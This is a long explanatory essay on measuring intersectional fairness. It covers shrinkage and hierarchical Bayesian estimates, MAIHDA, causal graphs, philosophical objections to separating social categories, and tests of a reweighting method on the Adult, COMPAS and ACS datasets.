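Suppose 8 people belong to an intersection and 2 of them have a positive outcome, an observed rate of 0.25. An additive model fitted to everyone predicts a rate of 0.5 for them. Suppose true rates vary around their additive predictions with a variance of 0.01 (a standard deviation of 10 percentage points).

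The observed rate is a poor guide on its own. If the true rate is near 0.5, the sampling variance with 8 people is 0.5 × 0.5 / 8, or about 0.031. The standard formula gives the observed rate a weight of

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.031) = 0.24,

and the additive prediction gets the remaining 0.76. The estimate is therefore 0.24 × 0.25 + 0.76 × 0.5 = 0.44. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it shrinks the gap between the observed rate and the prediction. Here, a gap of 25 points becomes a gap of 6.

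With the same observed rate in larger intersections, the result changes quickly:

| People | Positives | Weight on the observed rate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| 24 | 6 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| 80 | 20 | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| 800 | 200 | 0.97 | 0.26 |

Shrinkage reintroduces separable disadvantage as a default assumption. Enough data can override it, but small groups have the least data. If the true rate for the eight-person intersection is 0.25, an auditor using this method will on average see only a quarter of the shortfall.

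Shrinking estimates toward the additive prediction is still sensible when the analyst has to estimate many intersections. If the variance of 0.01 is right, the typical error for groups of eight falls from about 18 points to about 9. That improvement is an average across intersections, and estimates get worse for the groups that depart most from the additive prediction.

The variance matters as much as the number of people, and the analyst has to estimate it from all the intersections together. Suppose 31 of 32 intersections match their additive predictions exactly and one falls 30 points short. The variance is then 0.3² / 32, or about 0.003, and the weight for a group of eight falls to 0.08. The estimate would show a shortfall of only 2 or 3 points. This method is most likely to miss harms confined to one intersection, such as a practice that harms only Black women, which is one of the possibilities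 Crenshaw described.

The target that estimates shrink towards also matters. *MESD* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) measures whether a program's explanations of its decisions are equally stable for every intersection. It gives the score of an intersection of n people a weight of n / (n + λ) and pulls it towards the average for everyone with the same outcome. With λ at 25, a group of 8 gets a weight of 8 / 33 = 0.24, the same as in the example. But a common average ignores the main effects too. If explanations were less stable for all Black people and for all women, this method would shrink that shared part of Black women's disadvantage, while shrinking towards an additive prediction would keep it.

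Medical statisticians face a similar choice when they estimate how well a drug works for different kinds of patients. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) compares models that each handle one attribute, such as age or sex, with a single model that includes all of them. A one-attribute model cannot separate the effects of age and sex if the older patients are mostly women.

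### Hierarchical Bayesian estimates

In the example, the additive prediction and the variance were simply given. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness*, estimate both at once, together with the uncertainty in each. Their hierarchical model has three levels:

1. Each membership has a coefficient, and the coefficients of an intersection's memberships add up to a prediction.
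2. The intersection's own value comes from a bell curve centred on that prediction. The model estimates the width of the curve from the data.
3. A standard formula converts this value, which is on the scale of log-odds, into a rate between 0 and 1.

The more closely the intersections follow the additive pattern, the narrower the estimated curve and the more heavily the model shrinks its estimates, giving less weight to each intersection's own data. The analyst gets a range of plausible rates for every intersection and uses these to calculate a range for differential fairness, the measure ε that compares the best-treated and worst-treated intersections.

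Foulds and colleagues compared this model with simpler ones on census data and on COMPAS, the dataset of criminal defendants. One rival was naive Bayes, which assumes that memberships are independent among people with the same outcome. This is the conditional independence that Diana and Tolbert assume among positives, extended to negatives as well. Another was ordinary logistic regression, which is additive and allows no departures. Each model estimated a classifier's ε from 1% of the data, and Foulds and colleagues measured how far the estimate was from a reference value based on the full dataset:

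| Method | Assumption | Error on census data | Error on COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | None | 2.11 | 0.54 |
| Counting with a constant added | None | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| Naive Bayes | Conditional independence | 1.61 | 2.08 |
| Logistic regression | Additive effects | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| Hierarchical model | Additive by default | 0.34 | 0.39 |

(The last three rows use the Bayesian version of each model.)

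Assuming conditional independence did badly on both datasets, and on COMPAS it was much worse than counting. An error of 2.08 means the estimated ratio between the extreme intersections was off by a factor of eight. Assuming additive effects did well. Allowing departures from additivity helped on one dataset and hurt on the other, and two datasets are too few to show whether it is better overall. The reference value is also the median of the same models' estimates on the full data, so the comparison favours models that agree with the others.

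The hierarchical model predicted the rates in new data better than both kinds of counting in every test, though it was never the best method. Foulds and colleagues recommend it for its reliability. They also used it to compare COMPAS's risk labels with defendants' actual reoffending. The value of ε was about 0.5 higher for the labels, with half of the plausible values for this difference falling between 0.35 and 0.65, so the system probably widened existing disparities.

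Even this model did not remove the problem of small groups. Before the analysis, Foulds and colleagues merged Native Americans with "other" in the census data, and Asian and Native American defendants with "other" in COMPAS, because these groups had so few members. An estimate of ε computed after such a merger cannot show how a classifier treats each of the merged groups.

### MAIHDA

Social epidemiologists study health inequalities with a closely related model called multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy (MAIHDA). It treats an intersection as a social context that people live in, like a school or a neighbourhood. For example, *Intersectional relationships between age, sex, ethnicity, nationality and experience of racism* uses it to estimate how likely people in different intersections in the UK are to experience racism, and to assess whether the separate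 effects of the attributes account for the differences.

Evans, Leckie and colleagues (2024), in *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity*, demonstrate the method on simulated blood sugar measurements for 33,000 people. Sex, race, education, income and age divide them into 384 intersections. The analyst fits two models:

1. The first model contains only an overall average, a departure for each intersection and a departure for each individual. In the simulated data, the variance is 9.33 between intersections and 90.26 between individuals within them. Intersections therefore account for 9.4% of the total variance.
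2. The second model adds main effects for the five attributes. The departure for each intersection now covers only what the main effects cannot explain, and the variance between intersections falls from 9.33 to 0.80.

The variance falls by 91.4%, which analysts report as the additive share. The remaining 8.6% is the share due to interactions. The data are simulated, so these percentages are not evidence about real blood sugar.

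The second model has 13 coefficients and one variance for the interactions, while a conventional regression with every interaction would need 384 coefficients. Leckie et al. (2025), in *The statistical advantages of multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity*, note that including so many leads to overfitting, which means mistaking noise for real differences. They find that MAIHDA predicts intersection averages more accurately than simple averages do, especially when the model includes main effects. The size of the advantage depends on the pattern of inequality.

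The tutorial's figures show how strong the additive default can be. An intersection's observed average gets half the weight when its sampling variance equals the variance between intersections. This takes about 10 people in the first model and about 113 (90.27 / 0.80) in the second. Only 107 of the 384 intersections have at least 100 people. The better the additive pattern fits overall, the more people an intersection needs before its own data can outweigh that pattern.

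Evans and colleagues cite simulations in which the estimates were accurate with an average of about 10 people per intersection. Researchers have since used 10 as a working minimum. *Intersectional inequality in general and central obesity*, a study of participants in the UK Biobank health database, merges categories until every intersection has at least 10 people. It places Indian participants in a broader Asian category and household incomes above £100,000 in a category for incomes above £52,000. Estimates that are accurate overall can still be far off for a few intersections, as the eight-person example showed.

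Some researchers value shrinkage as protection against false alarms when testing hundreds of interactions, because it pulls most chance findings towards zero. Bell, Holman and Jones argue in *Using Shrinkage in Multilevel Models to Understand Intersectionality* that this protection depends on assumptions that real data are likely to violate.

### What the additive share measures

Critics have also questioned what the main effects and interactions in MAIHDA mean. *Math versus meaning in MAIHDA* reports simulations with known interactions and concludes that researchers cannot read a main effect in the usual way, as the effect of one attribute when the attributes it interacts with are at a reference value. *Understanding unequal ageing* describes an exchange in which Evans and co-authors called such concerns unfounded. The paper concludes that the method has clear advantages but requires careful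 interpretation.

Suppose four intersectional groups of equal size would each have an average score of 100, but an unfair practice lowers the average for Black women to 80. The practice affects nobody else, so the disadvantage is entirely specific to that intersection.

| | Actual average | Additive prediction | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 100 | 105 | −5 |
| White women | 100 | 95 | +5 |
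| Black men | 100 | 95 | +5 |
| Black women | 80 | 85 | −5 |

The additive model attributes a loss of 10 points to being Black and another 10 to being a woman, although Black men and white women have lost nothing. These main effects account for two-thirds of the variance between the four averages, but a high additive share doesn't show that each attribute does harm on its own. The interaction for Black women is only −5, the same as for white men. Adding the last two columns still gives the right average for every intersection, so the method can predict averages well even when its explanation of them is misleading.

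The share also depends on the scale. For yes-or-no outcomes, MAIHDA usually adds effects on the log-odds scale, as *Intersectionality in Digital Health Literacy and Digital Health Application Use in Germany* does for the use of health apps. At the firm with two biased screeners, multiplying the penalties gave Black women's actual acceptance rate of 20%. Adding them in percentage points gave zero, and adding them in log-odds gives 10%. Both sums are below the actual rate, so a MAIHDA analyst, like one who adds percentage points, would report an interaction in Black women's favour.

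A MAIHDA package on R-universe offers two ways of calculating the additive share. According to its documentation, they use different estimators, so the results can be close but not identical.

### Causal graphs

None of these regressions shows what produces a disparity. A causal graph represents an analyst's assumptions about what does, with an arrow from each cause to its effects. In many graphs used in fairness research, race and sex are starting points, with no arrow between them and no common cause. Kusner, Loftus and co-authors use such a graph for law school admissions in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). Their equations for grades and test scores have separate terms for race and sex and no interaction between them. The graph therefore assumes membership independence, and the equations assume separable disadvantage.

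This may be reasonable for race and sex, but it is not for race and neighbourhood. Suppose a lender looks only at applicants' postal codes and approves 80% of people from one area and 40% from another. Three-quarters of white applicants live in the first area, and three-quarters of Black applicants live in the second. The lender then approves 70% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants. A regression on race and postal code would give race an effect of zero, since approval rates within each area are equal. What an analyst should conclude depends on the graph:

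- If segregation leads Black people to live in the second area, there is an arrow from race to neighbourhood. The whole gap of 20 points is then an effect of race that works through neighbourhood.
- If race and neighbourhood only share an earlier cause, such as where a family's ancestors settled, the same gap exists but race does not produce it.
- If race and neighbourhood are unconnected starting points, both areas should have the same racial mix. The data contradict this, so the analyst has to reject the graph.

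The data fit the first two graphs equally well, so the analyst needs outside knowledge, such as the history of housing discrimination in the city, to choose between them. If the analyst picks the wrong graph, the answer will be wrong no matter how many applicants are in the dataset.

Liam Kofi Bright, Daniel Malinsky and Morgan Thompson argue in *Causally Interpreting Intersectionality Theory* (2016) that causal graphs can make claims about intersectionality testable. One such claim is that the effect of belonging to two groups differs from the sum of the separate effects, and another is that some causes operate only at an intersection. For instance, a workplace ban on certain braided hairstyles might affect the careers of Black women and hardly anyone else's. Both claims predict how an outcome would change if a cause were different. If the analyst has measured the relevant common causes,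 the data can support or undermine these predictions.

The layoffs at General Motors show why it helps to trace the steps between identity and outcome. In a causal graph, hiring date lies between identity and dismissal. An analyst who compared workers with the same hiring date would therefore remove the path that the five women were complaining about, and would find no effect of race or sex on the layoffs. Race and sex interacted in GM's hiring, and the seniority rule carried the effect of that interaction into the layoffs.

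A causal graph does not reduce the amount of data needed at each intersection. Arrows from race and sex to hiring show that both matter, but not whether their effects add, multiply or combine in some other way. To find out, the analyst still has to estimate outcomes for Black women, or assume a form for the equation and risk the errors of the additive models.

Ke Yang, Joshua Loftus and Julia Stoyanovich apply causal models to rankings in *Causal Intersectionality and Fair Ranking* (2021). They estimate how protected attributes affect candidates' scores, directly and through qualifications. They calculate the score each candidate would have had as a member of the same reference intersection, and rank everyone by these adjusted scores. Their example is a moving company that ranks applicants partly by how much weight they can lift. The analyst has to decide whether a difference in lifting ability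 between men and women can legitimately affect rank. If it can, the adjustment keeps the effect of that difference and removes only the other effects of gender.

The equations can include an interaction, so the correction for Black women need not equal the sum of the corrections for Black people and for women. If one attribute affects another, the calculation must also include that effect. In the lending example, changing an applicant's race would change where they were likely to live, and therefore their chance of approval. Such calculations require the analyst to describe the same applicant with a different race, and some philosophers deny that this makes sense.

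## The view that social categories cannot be separated

Causal graphs and regressions both represent a person as a list of attributes whose effects an analyst can separate and recombine. Some philosophers, legal scholars and computer scientists reject that premise. They argue that race, sex and class partly make one another what they are, so an analyst who looks for the right way to combine them is wrongly assuming that they can be separated.

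### Sex as a cause

*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) develops the argument through graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. The gap disappeared within departments, because women applied more often to departments with many applicants for each place. Judea Pearl's causal graph of the case has an arrow from sex to department choice and arrows from both to admission. Pearl treats the direct arrow from sex to admission as the discrimination. To measure it, an analyst can imagine having everyone apply to the maths department and changing only the sex on the application form.

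This calculation requires modularity, the assumption that an analyst can alter one mechanism in the graph without disturbing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that social categories do not satisfy this assumption, using Catholicism as an example. In their view, Sunday Mass and the pope's authority are part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, much as hydrogen and oxygen atoms constitute water, and a water molecule that loses a hydrogen atom is no longer water. If a graph had an arrow from being Catholic to attending Sunday Mass, modularity would imply that every Catholic could switch to Saturday services at a synagogue without changing what being Catholic means or any of its other effects.

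Hu and Kohler-Hausmann call maths a "male-y thing". More men than women apply to maths departments, and the people who decide on admissions associate the subject with men. Pearl's graph represents such patterns as effects of sex, but Hu and Kohler-Hausmann count many of them as part of what it means to be a man or a woman in our society. They therefore doubt that admission rates in an imaginary world where men and women applied equally to maths could show whether Berkeley discriminated in the real world.

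Some causal methods also count indirect effects of race, such as those through neighbourhood. But as an essay in Phenomenal World (2019) points out, the analyst still switches race between white and Black at the top of the causal graph.

### Attached earlobes

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main argument is about why discrimination is wrong. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them is being irrational and unkind, and may be breaching a duty to judge applicants on academic grounds. But rejecting women is a different kind of wrong, because attached earlobes have no social meaning. They would acquire one if schools and families steered people who have them towards the humanities and away from maths. Rejecting people for their earlobes would then resemble sex discrimination.

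The direct effect of sex therefore matters morally because of the wider patterns that the graph treats as separate effects. If an analyst isolates the direct effect by assuming those patterns do not exist, there is no longer a moral reason to care about it.

The argument is persuasive about what makes discrimination wrong, but less so about what analysts can measure. A banknote is money only because of social practices, yet an experimenter can hand someone a banknote and observe what they do with it. Similarly, researchers can send employers identical applications under different names and compare the replies. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that an analyst can vary a feature for one person, for example by telling a decision-maker that a particular Catholic rejects papal infallibility. They object that most interpretations of such experiments treat the result as the effect of the trait alone.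 Their case is stronger against calculations about a whole society rearranged, because the meaning of the category would probably change too.

### What an interaction term assumes

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann mostly discuss one category at a time. Applying their argument to intersections requires the further premise that the categories also constitute each other. Kong (2022), in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, finds this premise in an article by Sumi Cho, Crenshaw and Leslie McCall, who think of categories as "always permeated by other categories". If so, being a woman would be something different for Black women than for white women.

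In the earlier table of 1,000 job applicants, the employer accepts 45% of white men, 55% of white women, 70% of Black men and 30% of Black women. A regression with an interaction term reproduces these rates exactly. Starting from white men, it adds 10 points for being a woman and 25 for being Black, then subtracts 50 for being both:

45 + 10 + 25 − 50 = 30.

The 10 points are white women's lead over white men. Among Black applicants, women are 40 points behind men, so an analyst who used Black men as the baseline would report that being a woman is a 40-point disadvantage.

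A defender of the regression can reply that this is an interaction, meaning that the effect of sex depends on race. The critics object to treating both numbers as effects of one thing. They deny that the employer gave Black women a 10-point bonus as women and then took it back. Acceptance rates cannot settle the dispute, because both descriptions fit the data perfectly.

The disagreement matters in practice when a group is small. An analyst who uses data on white women to estimate the rate for a handful of Black women assumes that the two groups have something relevant in common. Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues (2023), in *Factoring the Matrix of Domination*, criticise Foulds and colleagues' Bayesian model on this point. They want researchers to state the social assumptions behind such methods as well as the statistical ones, but they do not reject the methods themselves.

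### Objections to the statistical model

Critics of fairness research object to its statistical models, its categories, and its neglect of the institutions that produce disadvantage. Better models can resolve the first objection and part of the second, but almost none of the third.

Kong's example of commercial face recognition shows how an additive model can be wrong. In tests by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, error rates were below 1% for white men, at most 7.1% for white women and at most 12.0% for Black men, but at least 20.8% for Black women. Even the highest rates for white women and Black men add up to only 19.1%, so an additive model would have predicted too few errors for Black women. Adding an interaction term or counting Black women separately would correct this.

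Wang (2025) argues in *Identities are not Interchangeable* that researchers are also wrong to build a single method for all dimensions of identity, such as race, gender and disability. One benchmark for language models started with 16 stereotypes, including that women should not work in science and technology and that Asians are bad at driving. Its developers then applied every stereotype to every stereotyped group. The resulting test sentences included the claim that Asians should not work in science and technology, which is close to the opposite of the usual stereotype.

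Older measures have the same problem. The Bogardus scale measures prejudice partly by asking people whether they would marry someone from another group. The answers can reveal racism, but they are a poor measure of a heterosexual person's sexism. American courts also examine a government's use of race more strictly than its use of gender, so an algorithm that uses gender may be lawful where a similar one that uses race is not.

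Wang cites studies in which hate speech detectors built for a particular group or axis work better than generic ones, partly because abusive language varies with its target. More specific models can therefore solve part of the problem. Wang also accepts that generic measures often work well, and that applying an existing measure of wage gaps to disabled people could draw attention to a neglected group. Wang asks only that researchers justify taking a method from one axis to another. Diana and Tolbert's retention rates are more like wage gaps than stereotypes, since losing good candidates from the data harms any group. But evidence that their method works for race and sex would not show that it works for disability.

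### Objections to the categories

A model can use only the categories that someone has recorded. Kong discusses Sasha Costanza-Chock's account of going through airport body scanners as a nonbinary person. The operator must select "male" or "female", and the scanner compares the passenger's body with a statistical norm for that sex. Either choice triggers an alarm for Costanza-Chock. An auditor checking for equal false alarm rates across every combination of race and gender could not calculate the rate for nonbinary passengers, because the system has no such category.

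Adding the category would help, but analysts would still have to decide how to use it. Wang notes that counting multiracial people in two racial groups may be informative, while counting nonbinary people as both men and women could be harmful.

Kong argues that the usual approach to intersectional fairness faces a dilemma. If researchers protect every possible intersection, they must keep splitting groups until only individuals remain. If they stop earlier, the choice of groups is arbitrary, which is the fault they set out to correct. Suppose a company has promoted many Asian men with work visas and degrees from East Coast universities, but few Asian men with US citizenship and West Coast degrees. A hiring algorithm trained on its records would favor the first kind of applicant. Researchers cannot tell from statistics alone whether the second kind needs protection or was just unlucky. Kearns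 and colleagues limit their guarantee to groups that are large enough and simple enough to audit, but Kong replies that a group may be rare in the data because of oppression.

Wang thinks infinite regress is a serious problem "only in the abstract", because the purpose of an analysis narrows the list of relevant categories. For a chatbot that teaches algebra, Wang would check whether it treats boys and girls alike, whether its word problems suit pupils from different cultures, and how it handles age and learning ability. Marital status would probably not matter. This is a good answer to the charge that any stopping point is arbitrary, since the task gives a reason to stop. But the choice of categories is still political. Wang suggests consulting the law and the history of discrimination, and Kong points out that the law was slow to recognise sexual orientation and gender identity.

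### Objections about institutions

An algorithm could treat every intersectional group equally and still leave the causes of disadvantage in place. In *Unfairness in AI* (2022), an essay for the Blog of the APA, Kong imagines an employer who hires 30% of applicants from each of eight groups defined by race, gender and disability, and argues that these equal rates are not enough for fairness.

In Kong's fuller example, thirty white men and three Black women apply to a graduate programme in philosophy. If the programme accepted both groups at equal rates, it might take ten of the men and one of the women. By one estimate from 2016, only about 40 Black women had ever earned a philosophy PhD in the United States, and Kong argues that equal rates would preserve that pattern. The programme might instead need to accept two or all three of the Black women. A statistical method could carry out this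 policy as easily as it equalises rates, but the reason for choosing the policy has to come from the history of the discipline.

Kong follows the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who defined justice as the elimination of structural oppression and thought theories of fair distribution paid too little attention to it. On this view, "weak" fairness means removing bias from an algorithm after the fact, and "strong" fairness means using algorithms to make society fairer. A program that predicts reoffending could help judges decide whom to imprison or help social services decide who needs support. Equalising its error rates does not determine which of these uses to choose.

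Ovalle and colleagues looked for this kind of analysis in 30 papers on intersectionality and AI fairness. They used six themes from the sociologists Patricia Hill Collins and Sirma Bilge, and counted a theme as present if a paper answered at least one of their questions about it. Almost all (97%) dealt with complexity, usually by considering many groups, but only 57% dealt with social context and 53% with power. When the threshold was raised to three questions, the share that dealt with relations between social structures fell from 60% to 7%. The sample is small and only 11 of the papers had three raters, so the exact percentages matter less than the pattern.

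Ovalle and colleagues also object to particular choices, such as Molina and Loiseau's "purely statistical" approach and its tolerance of discrimination against very small groups. They criticize Foulds and colleagues for testing methods on predictions of reoffending, which they regard as a product of selective policing. Other researchers take their standard of fairness from anti-discrimination law while citing Crenshaw, who showed how that law had failed Black women. A more accurate model would not answer these criticisms, which concern what researchers choose to study and whose interests they consider.

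### Whether claims about power are testable

Diana and Tolbert reply that theories of social power may have too little testable content. They cite a review by Greta Bauer and colleagues, who found that 17.5% of quantitative papers on intersectionality used categories without explicitly linking them to social power, and who treated this as superficial engagement with the theory. Diana and Tolbert answer that philosophers have criticised the link itself as hard to falsify and open to ad hoc hypotheses, citing work by Tommy Curry and by Bright, Malinsky and Thompson. Diana and Tolbert state the assumptions of their own model exactly, so those assumptions can be falsified with data.

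Testability is an advantage, but a testable assumption can still be false, and Diana and Tolbert admit that theirs may oversimplify how social power works. Bright, Malinsky and Thompson proposed a way to test intersectional claims with causal graphs, which suggests that at least some of these claims are testable.

Claims about particular institutions can often be tested. For example, anyone could check whether General Motors removed every Black woman from production by laying off its newest workers first. Kong attributes face recognition errors partly to the conditions under which low-paid workers label images, and cites interviews that Milagros Miceli and colleagues conducted with such workers in Argentina and Venezuela. Researchers could look for the same conditions elsewhere and check whether better conditions lead to better data. The broader claim that racism and sexism form a single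 structure is much harder to test, because almost any pattern of outcomes could fit it.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would answer that causal graphs also rest on an untested claim, that sex is a trait separate from its social effects. They agree with Pearl that researchers should state their theories openly, and propose "constitutive diagrams" to show which practices and beliefs make up a category. But they leave open how to decide which features belong in such a diagram. The testability objection is strongest here, because without a method for deciding, researchers who disagree about what constitutes being a woman have no agreed way to settle the matter.

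### The need to count

Proving discrimination usually requires counting people by category. The case against General Motors relied on the number of Black women it had hired. Wang and colleagues call sorting people into discrete groups "tenuous" but often necessary, and accept that quantitative work will always flatten differences within a group.

The critics largely accept the use of categories. Kong does not ask researchers to abandon them and considers equal rates across intersections a step forward. Ovalle and colleagues say that they "do not reject subgroup fairness outright". They object that researchers stop after counting. Kong also responds to the claim that ending oppression is beyond the scope of computer science, answering that it is not computer scientists' responsibility alone, but that biased algorithms affect prison sentences, jobs and loans outside the field. Kong therefore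 recommends working with the people involved, including defendants, prisoners, social workers and judges.

### Curry's objection about Black men

Curry objects that intersectional theory misdescribes Black men. The usual ranking treats being male as an advantage, so Black men should be better off than Black women. Curry draws on the subordinate male target hypothesis from social dominance theory, a psychological account of group conflict. The hypothesis holds that the dominant group directly targets the men of a subordinate group with hostility more than the women. The high imprisonment rate of Black men would be an example.

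In Inside Higher Ed, Curry discusses a rival explanation of the same findings. On that account, people think of men as the typical members of a minority, so minority women "may escape the more active forms of discrimination" but suffer from being ignored. Both explanations conflict with the prediction that each additional subordinate identity brings more discrimination of every kind. They disagree about whether the worse treatment of minority men shows that these men are the main targets or only the more visible ones.

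According to Daily Nous' *Philosopher Calls for Interdisciplinary & Empirically Informed Study of Black Manhood* (2017), Curry also said that scholars who use data to question gender theorists' assumptions about Black men usually face accusations of misogyny. In *Decolonizing the Intersection* (2021), he argues that intersectional theory borrows from feminist theories that repeat an older, racist claim that a violent subculture explains Black men's behaviour.

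Curry's objection counts against a fixed ranking of disadvantage, but not against the view that race and sex are inseparable. If being male protects white men but exposes Black men to the police, then the effect of being male depends on race. Wang makes a compatible point, that Black women and Black men experience racism differently, which does not imply that the women always fare worse. Kong's approach could also accommodate Curry's evidence, since it starts from how an institution treats people and does not need a ranking of identities. Anyone using it would have to accept, however, that Black men are the group most in need of protection in some institutions. To identify these institutions, researchers would have to compare Black men and Black women separately for each outcome.

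## How well methods work when memberships are dependent

Diana and Tolbert's correction assumes that group memberships are independent among positive examples, both before and after a biased filter removes some of them. Exact independence is rare in real populations, so users of the method need to know how far a pair of groups departs from it and how much error that causes.

One measure of dependence is the number of people in both groups divided by the number that the product rule predicts. This dependence ratio is 1 if memberships are independent, 2 if twice as many people as predicted belong to both groups, and 0 if nobody does. It also equals the rate of a characteristic in one group divided by the rate in the whole population. If 20% of a group and 10% of the population are poor, the ratio between group membership and poverty is 2.

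### Dependence in official statistics

American statistics contain some pairs that are almost independent and others that are far from it:

| Group | Characteristic | Share of the group | Share of everyone | Dependence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Has a disability (2024) | 13.1% | 12.6% | 1.04 |
| Women | In poverty (2025) | 11.1% | 10.2% | 1.09 |
| Hispanic people | In poverty (2025) | 13.9% | 10.2% | 1.36 |
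| Black people | In poverty (2024) | 18.4% | 10.6% | 1.74 |
| People with a disability | Aged 65 or over (2025) | 50% | about 22% | 2.3 |

The first row uses counts from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population by disability status*, which covers people aged 16 and over outside institutions such as prisons and nursing homes. The product rule predicts 17.4 million women with a disability, and the actual number was 18.0 million. The 2025 poverty rates come from the Congressional Research Service's *Poverty in the United States in 2025* (2026), and the 2024 rates come from UC Davis' *How do race and Hispanic origin relate to poverty?* (2025) and the Census Bureau's *Poverty in the United States*. The last row uses the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *People with a Disability* (2026). Half of people with a disability are 65 or over, compared with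 about 18% of people without one. About one person in eight has a disability, so about 22% of all people are 65 or over.

Race and sex probably belong near the top of the table. About half of newborns are girls whatever their race, so only differences in migration, imprisonment and life expectancy can make the share of women vary much by race among adults. If women made up 53% of Black adults and 51% of all adults, for example, the ratio would be 1.04.

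Race predicts poverty much better than sex does. The National Women's Law Center calculates in *National Snapshot Poverty Among Women Families in 2024* (2025) that 21.2% of Black women were poor, compared with 9.8% of white women and 8.4% of white men. These figures use the supplemental poverty measure, which counts taxes, benefits and some expenses that the official measure leaves out.

The choice of measure can create or remove a dependence between group memberships. Under the official poverty measure, 9.8% of people aged 65 or over were poor in 2025, close to the overall rate of 10.2%, so old age and poverty look almost independent. The supplemental measure subtracts medical costs, which are highest for older people. Under that measure, 15.4% of them were poor, compared with 13.1% of everyone, according to the Congressional Research Service. For the same population, the ratio of the older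 group's poverty rate to the overall rate rises from 0.96 to 1.18.

### How selection creates dependence

A dataset of arrests or applications contains only people selected by some process. As the earlier example of retention rates showed, memberships that were independent before selection stay independent if the selection rates multiply. Any other pattern of rates makes them dependent.

Take a town of 100,000 people in which race and sex are exactly independent:

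| | Residents | Arrest rate | People arrested |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 40,000 | 2% | 800 |
| White women | 40,000 | 1% | 400 |
| Black men | 10,000 | 6% | 600 |
| Black women | 10,000 | 1.5% | 150 |

Of the 1,950 people arrested, 750 are Black and 550 are women. The product rule predicts 212 Black women, but the actual number is 150, which is 0.71 times the prediction. Being Black triples the arrest rate for men but raises it by only half for women. If it tripled the rate for women too, the police would arrest 300 Black women and the product rule would hold exactly.

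An application rule can have the same effect without any unfair treatment. Suppose a scholarship is open to students who come from a rural area or whose parents did not attend university. Among 1,000 students, half meet each condition, and the two conditions are independent, so 250 students meet both and 250 meet neither. Among the 750 eligible students, the product rule gives 333 who meet both conditions, but the actual number is still 250. The conditions are dependent in this group because every eligible student whose parents attended university must be from a rural area. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox.

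Selection does not always change the ratio much. Among employed people in 2024, the ratio for being a woman and having a disability was 1.02, close to the 1.04 in the adult population. For old age and disability, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2023 employment figures give a ratio of 2.6 among workers, compared with about 2.3 in the population. An analyst therefore has to check the ratio among the selected people.

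### Tests on three datasets

Diana and Tolbert tested their method on three datasets that researchers often use to study fairness. Adult contains 48,842 census records, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. COMPAS contains 4,904 records of criminal defendants. ACS Employment contains 196,104 records from the American Community Survey, and the task is to predict whether a person has a job. The groups in all three datasets were categories of race and sex.

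They began by calculating the correlation between every pair of groups, first in the whole dataset and then among the positives. Many of the correlations were weak, and they barely differed between the two. They also ran chi-squared tests, which estimate how likely a dependence at least as strong as the observed one would be if two memberships were independent. These results were more mixed. COMPAS had the largest share of pairs with a significant dependence. In every dataset, slightly fewer pairs were significant among the positives than in the whole dataset.

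They then created a biased dataset from each original, so that they knew what a successful correction should recover:

1. They held back 20% of the records to test the trained models.
2. They set aside 20% of the rest as the small unbiased sample, which only their own method used.
3. They drew a random retention rate for each group and removed positives from the training data at those rates.
4. They estimated the retention rates from the biased data and the unbiased sample, reweighted the biased data, and trained a logistic regression on it.

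They repeated the whole procedure with 100 random seeds and compared five ways of preparing the training data:

- **Unbiased:** data without the filter, cut to the size of the biased dataset.
- **Biased:** the filtered data with no correction.
- **Reweighted:** the filtered data with Diana and Tolbert's weights.
- **SMOTE:** the filtered data plus artificial positives, made by blending similar real records until every combination of race and sex has equally many.
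- **Undersampling:** the filtered data after randomly discarding positives from the larger groups until the groups are equal in size.

Reweighting did well overall:

| Dataset | Approximate size of unbiased sample | Accuracy of reweighted model |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 7,800 | Close to the unbiased model |
| COMPAS | 800 | Slightly below the unbiased model and more variable |
| ACS Employment | 31,400 | About the same as the unbiased model |

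Diana and Tolbert present accuracy only as plots, including the precision, recall and F1 scores in their appendix, so the exact size of these differences is not available, but the order of the methods is clear. The biased model had a lower median accuracy than the reweighted one on all three datasets. On ACS Employment, SMOTE was more accurate than the biased model but less accurate than reweighting, and undersampling was the worst method. On Adult, SMOTE's accuracy fell far below its median for some seeds.

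The results for single groups were similar. On Adult, the reweighted model's accuracy was close to the unbiased model's for women, Black people, Pacific Islanders, American Indians and people of other races. On ACS Employment, it was close for all seven groups that Diana and Tolbert plotted, including Alaska Natives and Native Hawaiians. The biased model's accuracy varied more on ACS Employment than on the other datasets, which they tentatively attribute to that dataset's larger number of groups.

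In these experiments, reweighting worked with about 7,800 unbiased records for all the groups in Adult together, whereas the theorem's guarantee required at least 60,000 from each group at the retention rates in the earlier example. The experiments therefore support the claim that a small unbiased sample can be enough in practice, at least for logistic regression and the kind of bias simulated here.

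### Why COMPAS was harder

COMPAS had the largest share of significantly dependent pairs of memberships and the weakest results, so dependence may have caused the shortfall. The chi-squared results give this explanation some support. For two yes-or-no memberships, the test statistic is the number of records times the square of the correlation. With COMPAS's 4,904 records, a correlation has to reach about 0.028 to be significant at the 5% level, compared with about 0.009 for Adult and 0.004 for ACS Employment. COMPAS had the largest share of significant pairs even though the test had the least power on its data, which suggests that its dependencies were stronger.

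But COMPAS also had by far the smallest unbiased sample. For a group that makes up a tenth of the records, half of them positive, that sample would contain about 78 members. Random variation in the sample alone would typically put the estimated retention rate off by about 23%, compared with about 7% for Adult and 4% for ACS Employment. Errors of this size could lower the reweighted model's accuracy and make it more variable even if all memberships were independent.

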